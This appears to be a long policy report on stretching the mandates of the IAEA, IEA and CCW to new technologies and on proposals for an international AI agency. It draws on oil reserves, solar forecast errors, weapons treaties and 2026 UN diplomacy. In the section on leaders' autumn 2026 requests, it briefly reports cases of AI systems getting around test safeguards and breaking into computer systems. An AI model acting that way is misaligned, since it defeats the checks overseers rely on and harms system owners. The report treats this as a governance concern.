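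The range is wide because nobody knows precisely how buyers respond to prices. In the seven months to mid-October 2026, IEA members released about 330 million barrels, or 1.5 million a day, which is about 1.5% of world consumption. If a 10% rise in price makes people use 1% less oil, and nothing else changes, the extra supply lowers the price by about 15%. If people use 2% less, it lowers the price by about 7.5%. Traders who buy the released oil and store it would weaken the effect further.

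These calculations leave out any effect the stocks have in deterring embargoes. Exporters have not repeated the 1973 embargo against IEA members, and the reserves may have helped to discourage them. But oil now trades on a world market where a country refused by one seller can buy from another, which would also make such an embargo less attractive. The evidence for deterrence is therefore weak, though there is reasonably good evidence that the stocks have a modest effect on prices. The 1.5 million barrels a day from the stocks could not replace the 20 million that used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

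### How accurate are the IEA's projections?

The IEA has projected the world's total energy demand well but solar power badly. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, and summarise the results in pv magazine. The projections of world demand were largely accurate, but some regional projections were far off. China's energy use, for example, reached by 2010 the level that the agency had projected in 2004 for 2030.

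The errors for solar power were much larger, and nearly always underestimates. According to the German broadcaster DW, the 2010 *Outlook* implied about 85 GW of solar capacity worldwide by the end of 2017, but the actual figure was about 400 GW. The same edition overestimated nuclear capacity by more than 110 GW. In *IEA World Energy Outlook*, a review of the editions from 2000 to 2020, Teske finds that the agency also overestimated fossil fuels and carbon capture. Teske and the LUT group have long argued for energy systems based on renewables, but anyone can check the figures for installed capacity.

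Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* uses a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra to describe how the IEA kept underestimating solar growth. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay about level. If installations grow by 30% a year, a level projection misses more than two-thirds of the capacity added over seven years.

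The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* repeats the agency's standard reply that it publishes several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". This reply is partly convincing, because a scenario that includes only existing policies can be expected to come out too low if governments later adopt stronger ones, as many did for solar power.

Cautious assumptions about policy do not explain the whole error, however. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, used the LUT group's data to examine the scenarios that start from a climate goal and assume whatever policies would meet it. Solar installations exceeded those scenarios too, while nuclear power fell short of every one published since 2010. The agency must therefore also have misjudged how quickly solar panels would get cheaper and how fast people would install them.

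The reply does not cover the actual forecasts that the IEA also publishes. In May 2021 the agency expected 162 GW of new solar capacity in 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). The world installed well over 200 GW. It is hard to attribute an error that large, over only 19 months, to later policy changes.

The agency has since become much more optimistic about solar. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that by 2024 the agency's *Outlook* projected that solar would become the largest source of electricity by 2033. In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast for renewable capacity added between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, mainly because it expected less growth in solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). TaiyangNews' *IEA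 Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* (2025) reports that the Current Policies Scenario still keeps yearly solar additions at about the 2024 level, although the agency expected nearly 600 GW in 2025.

The IEA could make the same kind of mistake in its projections for AI. As it did with solar panels, the agency expects the fast growth of data centres to slow. This time it has named specific obstacles to growth, which outsiders can check, but its record is still a reason to take the higher scenarios seriously.

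### Have the weapons rules worked?

Nobody has confirmed that any army has used a laser designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, the same month states adopted the CCW's protocol banning such weapons. China reportedly stopped making the Norinco laser around 2000.

Most of the lasers that have caused trouble since then are of kinds the protocol allows. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing a laser at a military aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring the eyes of two crew members. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a laser. China denied the first accusation and said that in the second case its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a pointer.

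The protocol's effect is uncertain. Blinding lasers need a clear line of sight and work badly in smoke or fog, so armies might have lost interest in them anyway. The American cancellation is the best evidence that the ban mattered, because the army was about to buy the weapon and dropped it while the rules were being negotiated.

The CCW's other protocols have a worse record. Russia has accepted the amended mines protocol, which bans attaching booby traps to dead bodies, yet investigators have reported such traps in areas of Ukraine that Russian troops had left. The CCW has no inspectors, so it cannot check these reports.

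Compared with that protocol, the Ottawa treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines has had much larger effects on the countries that joined it. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries that make the weapon has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. New wars then pushed the number up to more than 6,000 in 2024. These counts include improvised mines laid by armed groups, which are not parties to either treaty, and they miss many victims in places that surveyors cannot reach.

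The separate treaty on cluster munitions shows a similar split between members and non-members. Its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions, and none is known to have used the weapon since the treaty's adoption in 2008. Russia, Ukraine and Syria, which never joined, have all used it. The Cluster Munition Monitor counted more than 1,100 casualties in 2022, most of them in Ukraine, and 314 in 2024.

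Selection explains part of this difference, as it does for nuclear weapons, because countries that expected to need mines or cluster munitions stayed out of the treaties banning them. But governments that destroyed their existing stocks did change their behaviour. The United States also stopped using anti-personnel mines almost entirely after 1991 without joining the Ottawa treaty, which suggests that the ban influenced some outsiders. That influence has limits, since the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024.

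In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of defence. Ukraine, also a member of the Ottawa treaty, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war withdraw until the war is over.

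The five states still belong to the CCW's amended mines protocol, so its limits on how armies lay mines still bind them. The weaker agreement still restricts states that have left the stronger one, and this is a better argument for it than anything in its own record.

### What separates success from failure?

| Case | Can outsiders measure it? | Did the great powers agree? | Who supplies the information? | What follows a breach? | Record |
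|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared nuclear material | Yes, though imprecisely at large plants | Mostly | IAEA inspectors | Report to the Security Council, possible sanctions | Good |
| Secret nuclear work | With difficulty | Sometimes | Intelligence agencies, exiles, inspectors | The same, if anyone finds out | Mixed |
| Emergency oil stocks | Yes, in barrels | Among IEA members | Governments and oil companies | Criticism; court action in the EU | Fair |
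| Blinding lasers | Hardly | Yes | Press and campaigners | Embarrassment | Good, but narrow |
| Mines and cluster munitions | Partly | No | Campaigners' yearly surveys | Stigma | Good among members, poor outside |

There are too few cases for a statistical test to separate the effects of these conditions. The best comparison is for measurement, because the same IAEA inspectors in Iraq, working under the same agreement, accounted for the declared fuel but missed the secret programme. This is fairly strong evidence that checking is easier when the object can be measured. Measurement isn't always necessary, since states kept to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers without it, probably because few armies wanted the weapon much.

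There is moderate evidence that agreement among the great powers helps these bodies reduce risks. A united Security Council backed the inspectors in Iraq in 1991, but its divisions now protect Iran. Members of the Ottawa treaty achieved a great deal without the United States, Russia or China, but some left once a great power outside the treaty seemed likely to attack them.

The evidence also moderately supports the idea that independent information helps reduce risks. Dai, a political scientist, notes that treaties differ greatly in who checks compliance, and that the nuclear treaty is unusual in having an organisation that inspects. Her explanation, cited by Peh and Park, is that governments want to know about one another's weapons programmes but find it hard to detect them cheaply on their own. The clearest example of inspectors supplying this information is the case of North Korea's false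 plutonium declaration. Governments that have intelligence about a violation sometimes keep it secret, partly because they fear that publicity would encourage others to cheat. Independent information can also be wrong, as the IEA's solar projections show.

The effect of consequences is the hardest to observe, since a threat that works leaves no violation to count. Kaplow (2015) finds that which nuclear agreements a state has joined affects how likely others are to take costly action if it seeks a bomb, so punishment is not automatic. Miller (2014) found that American sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but that the threat of them discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting one. North Korea had much less to lose from sanctions because it traded little with the West.

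## How far can the existing mandates stretch to new technologies?

Governments can extend the mandates of the IAEA, the IEA and the CCW to new technologies in four ways. They can read the founding text broadly enough to cover a new technology. They can use powers the text already gives them, for example by voting for a new programme. They can amend the text or add a protocol. Or they can write a separate treaty and ask the body to carry it out, which is how the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA most of its present inspection work.

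Reinterpreting a mandate or holding a vote is usually enough to extend research and advice to a new technology. New duties for states are harder to create, and each body has its own rules for creating them.

| Route | IAEA | IEA | CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reading | Works if members accept it | Works if members accept it | Works if no party objects |
| Members' decision | Simple majority; two-thirds for money | Weighted majority for studies and advice; unanimity for new duties | Consensus |
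| Amendment or protocol | Two-thirds of votes cast, then acceptance by two-thirds of members; binds all members | Unanimity | Consensus in practice, then 20 acceptances; binds only states that accept |
| Separate treaty | The treaty's parties ask, and the Board agrees | The Governing Board agrees | No organisation exists to take on the task |

### Small reactors, fusion and AI inside nuclear plants

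Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA aims to enlarge "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Article III lists what the agency may do, including research, safety standards and safeguards, and nearly all of it must relate to atomic energy. The mandate covers AI inside a nuclear plant because the agency may write safety standards for everything that affects the plant's safety.

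The IAEA's mandate also covers small reactors, since they run on the same materials as large ones. The difficulty is paying for inspections at many more sites. At the rough 2026 average of €57,000 per field verification, 100 more a year would cost about €5.7 million, or 3% of the verification budget.

The IAEA's mandate covers fusion only partly. Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025) lists fusion among the technologies expected to take off soon, and the agency can already support fusion research and write safety guidance. Safeguards are harder to apply because most designs would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, while the Statute's definitions of nuclear material cover only uranium, plutonium, thorium and whatever the Board adds. The Board could arguably vote by simple majority to add tritium, which weapons designers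 use to make bombs more powerful. But under the standard safeguards agreement, an addition binds a state only if that state accepts it.

A fusion reactor's neutrons could also turn uranium into plutonium, which is the best reason for inspectors to take an interest in these plants. In a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, any uranium at the plant would already be under safeguards, so inspectors mainly need to know that the plant exists and have the right to visit it.

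### Could the IAEA oversee AI in general?

Article III.A.5 of the IAEA's statute has the most promising wording for a wider mandate. It lets the agency apply safeguards "to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask. The phrase "in the field of atomic energy" appears later in the sentence and limits what a single state can request. A lawyer could therefore argue that countries with an AI treaty may ask the agency to verify compliance with it.

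This argument is weak because Article II still confines the agency's aims to atomic energy, and the inspectors' rights in Article XII concern things like reactor designs and accounts of fissionable material. Neither article would entitle an inspector to test an AI model or count a company's chips. If members could not settle the disagreement themselves, Article XVII would normally send it to the International Court of Justice. Amending the Statute would be safer. Both routes are only legal possibilities, since most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want a new agency.

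Under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of the members have accepted it, though a state that objects can withdraw. A large majority could therefore give the agency a role in AI over American and Chinese objections. But it could not make either country accept inspections, because safeguards would still require each state's consent. The agency might also lose the United States as a member, because US law ends the government's authority to take part if the Senate formally rejects an amendment that the other members have brought into force.

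Amendments are also extremely slow. On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved one that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. By June 2025 it had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* also lists Niger and Senegal, which brings the total to 70. The IAEA now has 181 members, so the threshold is 121. Forty-one of the acceptances came before the end of 2004. There have been about 1.3 a year since then, and at that rate the remaining 51 needed would take nearly 40 years.

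Part of the delay is political. Kazakhstan has campaigned for the amendment and listed 17 countries that belong to none of the agency's regional groups, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). The United States, Russia, China and India, whose own seats are secure, have not accepted the amendment.

Neglect probably matters more. Another amendment from 1999 would let the agency adopt its budget every two years instead of every year. It puts no state's seat at risk, yet the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists only 62 states. The agency already plans its work in two-year programmes, so governments have little reason to hurry.

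CCW parties can amend their treaty much faster because they need only 20 acceptances. In December 2001 they extended the treaty to civil wars, and the extension took effect in May 2004. But a change binds only the states that accept it, so different states have different obligations.

An AI programme at the IAEA would also have to compete for money within a budget that members have frozen. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves technical cooperation to depend on voluntary contributions. Verification actually takes 39% of the operating budget, but other developing countries also want more technical help and would probably resist paying for AI inspectors first.

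The best argument for using the IAEA to govern AI is that it already has trained inspectors, makes decisions by majority vote and can report to the Security Council. But its inspectors know how to measure uranium and would have to learn almost everything about AI. Governments would also bring their disputes over Iran into any decision about AI.

### AI in nuclear command

States have kept the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders outside the IAEA's mandate, although these seem a more natural subject for a nuclear agency. AI in these systems might misread a warning, or speed up events too much for leaders to question it.

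In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico. The resolution demands human control over nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that rule out a launch decision by AI. It directs further work to disarmament forums and meetings of treaty parties, and does not mention the IAEA.

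France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against the text in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it in the final vote.

Several nuclear-armed states have already accepted that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China affirmed this in November 2024, and France and Britain have similar policies. The United States repeated its commitment to a human "in the loop" in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. These governments seem to object mainly to other countries setting conditions for their arsenals.

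A promise that a human will make the launch decision also doesn't cover the software that informs it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the command system could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A president could then make the decision personally but base it on a false alarm.

The Global Commission on REAIM, a panel linked to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has proposed a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. An IAEA role in checking compliance is only a legal possibility, which could be based on Article III.B.1 of the agency's Statute. That article requires the IAEA to act in line with disarmament agreements made under UN policies.

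The best argument for giving the IAEA the task is its long experience of protecting confidential nuclear information. But inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret software a government owns, and the government could replace that software the day after they left. All nine nuclear-armed states would probably refuse. They also boycotted the conference where the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control on 4 December 2026, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch published by 95.5 WSB. For now, published national policies and direct talks between the nuclear powers are more realistic.

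### Could the IEA make data centres report their electricity use?

The IEA can already study data centres, but it would need new powers to make governments collect figures from the companies that run them. Its founding treaty has rules on data from oil companies, but a court or a sceptical government would be unlikely to read those rules as covering Google or Microsoft.

The IEA's Governing Board would need only a majority vote to recommend reporting, but a unanimous vote to make it compulsory. So far the agency has only asked companies to disclose more. A compulsory system is legally possible under its treaty but has not been set up.

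Reporting would take little extra work, because companies already know how much electricity they buy and national statistical offices send the IEA yearly questionnaires on electricity. A useful report would give each large site's electricity consumption, the power of its computing equipment and the capacity of its grid connection. Analysts could then measure the average load instead of estimating it.

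American technology companies would probably resist because rivals could use these figures to estimate how much computing power they have. The treaty already protects trade secrets in oil data, and the IEA could similarly publish only national totals. That might not satisfy the US government, which has already threatened to leave the agency. The IEA could lose its largest contributor in a dispute over data centres, which is the best argument against imposing a reporting duty.

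The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the projected growth in data centres' electricity consumption to 2030, so a reporting system that covered neither would track only about a fifth of that growth. China is an IEA association country and would not have to report even if every full member agreed. Companies could also build data centres in other countries outside the IEA, such as the Gulf states, although they are more likely to choose those places for their cheap power than to avoid reporting.

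Willing IEA members could start with a "special activity", which other members cannot block. They could agree on a common reporting form and invite China and India to use it. The EU already collects such data, so the main gain would come from countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain. The gain would be modest, but regulators could compare figures across borders.

### Decision-support AI, drones and cyber operations in the CCW

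Software that helps officers choose targets is hard to address in a CCW protocol because it may never fire a weapon. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran in early 2026. The definition that the CCW's expert group agreed on in September excludes such software.

The best argument for covering software that suggests targets is that a person's approval can become a formality. An officer who has to review 50 suggested targets an hour has 72 seconds for each. If the officer accepts nearly all of them, the result may differ little from letting a weapon choose. The argument against is that armies also use the same software to sort intelligence, plan supplies and avoid civilians, so a rule on the software itself would cover far too much. A rule on how people check its suggestions would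 be easier to defend, but the parties would first have to agree by consensus that this falls within the CCW's mandate.

Remotely piloted drones are much easier to fit into the treaty because they carry ordinary explosives. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that their growing use in wars from Ukraine to Africa has led to calls for a treaty. But Secretary-General António Guterres asked the November review conference for binding rules on autonomous weapons specifically. Almost every large army would oppose a protocol on all armed drones. Such a protocol could forbid attacks on civilians, as the incendiary weapons protocol does, but existing law already forbids those attacks with any weapon.

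Cyber operations fit the CCW's mandate worst. Code that shuts down a hospital's computers can do great harm, but lawyers would struggle to call it a conventional weapon. The UN already holds separate talks on cyber security, and states that dislike new rules could use a second set of talks under the CCW to delay both.

| Possible extension | Who has proposed it? | Legal route | Likely opponents | Cost |
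|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA work on small reactors, fusion and AI in plants | Under way | Existing powers | Few | Low for advice, higher for inspections |
| IAEA oversight of AI in general | Legal possibility only | Amendment | United States, other AI powers, states wanting more technical aid | High: new inspectors and laboratories |
| IAEA checks on AI in nuclear command | Global Commission proposed a treaty; IAEA role is a legal possibility only | Separate treaty | All nuclear-armed states | High, if inspectors got access |
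| Compulsory data-centre reports to the IEA | Legal possibility only | Unanimous decision | United States, technology companies | Low |
| CCW protocol on decision-support AI | Legal possibility only | Consensus on a mandate, then a protocol | United States, Russia | More meetings, then legal reviews |
| CCW protocol on all armed drones | Legal possibility only | Protocol | Most large armies | More meetings, then changes to tactics |
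| CCW rules on cyber operations | Legal possibility only | Probably an amendment | Major cyber powers | More meetings, duplicating existing talks |

### Military AI outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly has begun to deal with the military uses of AI that the CCW leaves out. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* reports that multilateral talks on military AI covered only autonomous weapons until late 2024. A resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea then widened the subject to other military uses. A second resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, according to UNODA. The United States and Russia opposed it, but it passed in committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

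Klare reports that participants at the June 2026 talks considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected binding measures and the United States stayed away. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join.

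Another forum's decision rule would matter as much as its subject. Just Security suggests that the United States and Russia might be more willing to join if every outcome needed consensus, since they could then block anything they disliked. Russia wants consensus and has suggested using the UN Disarmament Commission, which already requires it. But American objections to discussing new technologies there had already kept the commission from meeting formally in 2026. After twelve years of talks in the CCW, a second consensus forum seems unlikely to produce binding rules. It could still help states exchange information about testing and training, which they can do without a treaty.

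Majority voting would let other states write rules without the great powers' permission. China voted for the Geneva talks and supports a new UN process, so at least one great power would be involved. But the rules would have little effect on American or Russian armies unless those governments later accepted them. The General Assembly's majorities also shrink on other AI questions. In November 2026, a committee approved a draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

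The REAIM summits avoid vetoes by asking governments to endorse voluntary principles. More than 50 countries endorsed the first document, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 the next, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, now lists 45. Its 20 principles cover subjects such as human responsibility, testing and training. According to RSIS, the declaration leaves out the Global Commission's proposals for a nuclear agreement, a permanent dialogue and an expert network.

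The United States had endorsed both earlier documents and China the first, but neither endorsed this one. The summits remain useful for bringing companies and armies together, but they are becoming less useful as a source of rules for the leading military powers. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

Those powers are more willing to pay for research. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security in June 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR planned to launch in October both a forum for governments, companies and researchers and work on voluntary guidelines for the companies that build military AI.

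## Should AI have an agency like the IAEA?

AI needs an international body that sets common tests for the most powerful models and can eventually check whether developers apply them. But governments can't create one by copying the IAEA, which mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect companies in the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, and neither has agreed to such inspections.

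### From OpenAI's proposal to the UN's "not yet"

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the comparison famous in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of ability or computing power. Such an agency could inspect systems, limit how companies release them and require audits. Each country would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

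Altman returned to the idea at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That September, he, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk called for slower AI development, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Companies that ask for regulation may hope to shape it or burden smaller rivals, so their support is weak evidence that an agency would work. Still, their support makes it harder to argue that the industry would never accept inspectors.

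UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked that the IAEA had expert knowledge and some regulatory power, however limited, but added that only member states could create such a body.

Researchers soon proposed more detailed designs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) described four possible bodies: a commission of experts to establish the facts, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give more countries access to AI, and a joint laboratory for safety research.

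*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an agency that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check whether it did so properly. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The system would not cover military AI.

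In September 2024 a UN advisory body appointed by Guterres considered an AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, said that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime it proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

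### The panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the advisory body's report with helping to create them. They write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had urged the advisory body to propose a panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also worked with Ho on the four designs, is one of the co-chairs.

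The panel published its first report shortly before the Dialogue met. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* says the report warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, whether or not anyone deliberately misuses it. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the panel was particularly concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents work so fast and in such numbers that a person's approval can become a formality. The panel also wrote that AI's safety will depend largely on developers' goodwill unless independent experts test it as rigorously as medicines and aircraft.

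A national regulator generally has to approve a medicine or an aircraft before a company can sell it. The IAEA does not approve reactors this way, so the panel's finding supports compulsory testing before release more directly than it supports an IAEA for AI.

The panel makes no policy recommendations. It can't order a company to hand over data, so it depends on published research and on what developers choose to disclose. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance independence with political legitimacy. The American vote suggests that this panel will struggle for acceptance in the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

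The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought some 4,000 delegates to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Dialogue lets those countries be heard but can't bind anyone. It meets again in New York in May 2027, and The Stack reports signs that UN leaders will then press governments to consider a treaty.

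### What leaders asked for in the autumn of 2026

Norway and Finland made the most specific request for a new institution. On 21 September, they published a joint statement with leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states had signed (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

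The signatories point to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. They want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

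The statement leaves the hardest decisions open. It directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. "Enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors, and the statement doesn't mention penalties. For convening states, the IEA's emergency system is a closer model than anything at the IAEA. When IEA staff find a large enough loss of oil supply, the Governing Board has to meet within days. A similar rule for AI would keep governments from delaying discussion of a dangerous new capability.

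Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for Secretary-General, used stronger language that month. She told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report. She also said the United States and China had to agree on AI's future, but the report mentions no plan for an institution. Taken literally, her comparison would favour both countries, because they are among the five recognised nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets keep their weapons.

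On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that can't do this alone. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account.

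This is much less than the agency Guterres favoured in 2023. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. States could plausibly agree on such a framework within a year, but not on an inspectorate. Without a treaty, though, the independent overseers would see only what companies and governments chose to show them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

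The Bridgetown summit was not meant to negotiate a text. It produced a call for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for these countries to share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted foreign models to be sold only with a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off access in an emergency.

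France has gathered companies as well as governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's statement on AI safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the statement lacked enforcement. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, which would provide some.

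### Washington and Beijing

The United States accepts voluntary promises by companies but opposes an international authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. He generally played down AI risk that month, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he promoted what he called "Super Intelligence" while other leaders at the General Assembly sought safeguards.

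China speaks more favourably of international governance and has started its own organisation. Mills reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. China has presented it largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, which is very different from inspecting Chinese developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and China as moving further apart.

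America, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement when the Dutch government published it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. America and China planned to take some part in the Bridgetown summit, where organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The summit excluded military AI, which probably made it easier for the two countries to attend.

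Supporters of a new institution also disagree about where to put it. The European Commission signed the September statement, whose third request is to UN members, but in November the EU objected to a General Assembly draft on the UN's role in non-military AI.

### Grossi's doubts

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told RIA Novosti in a July 2026 interview that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to keep track of everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone claim to manage it all together. He preferred a practical approach, with some common criteria and minimum guarantees from leading companies, and cited the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The article's headline, that he opposed global control over AI, overstates his remarks.

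The IAEA doesn't track the whole nuclear industry either. Its safeguards cover a few materials, and an AI agency could likewise focus on a few of the most powerful models. Somebody would also have to write Grossi's common criteria and check the companies' guarantees, which is much of what supporters want an agency to do. His remark is therefore a better argument against regulating all of AI than against a narrow agency.

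He may also have had a political reason for caution. The United States can veto any candidate for Secretary-General, and the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Mr. Rafael Mariano Grossi* records that Argentina had nominated him. But the remark fits his other statements. Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, an article by the head of a company that makes AI tools for diplomats, quotes him as calling AI "in and by itself neutral".

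### Uranium, chips and files

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 13 minutes. The owner would still have the original, so an inventory like the IAEA's would show nothing missing.

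A common proposal is for inspectors to monitor chips rather than the models themselves. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of advanced chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a model file. This is a good approach until a model has been trained. After that, a thief can steal the model or a developer can publish it for anyone to download, so an agency would have to act before release. The IAEA has more time, because a state that has bought a reactor still needs to separate plutonium before it can make a bomb.

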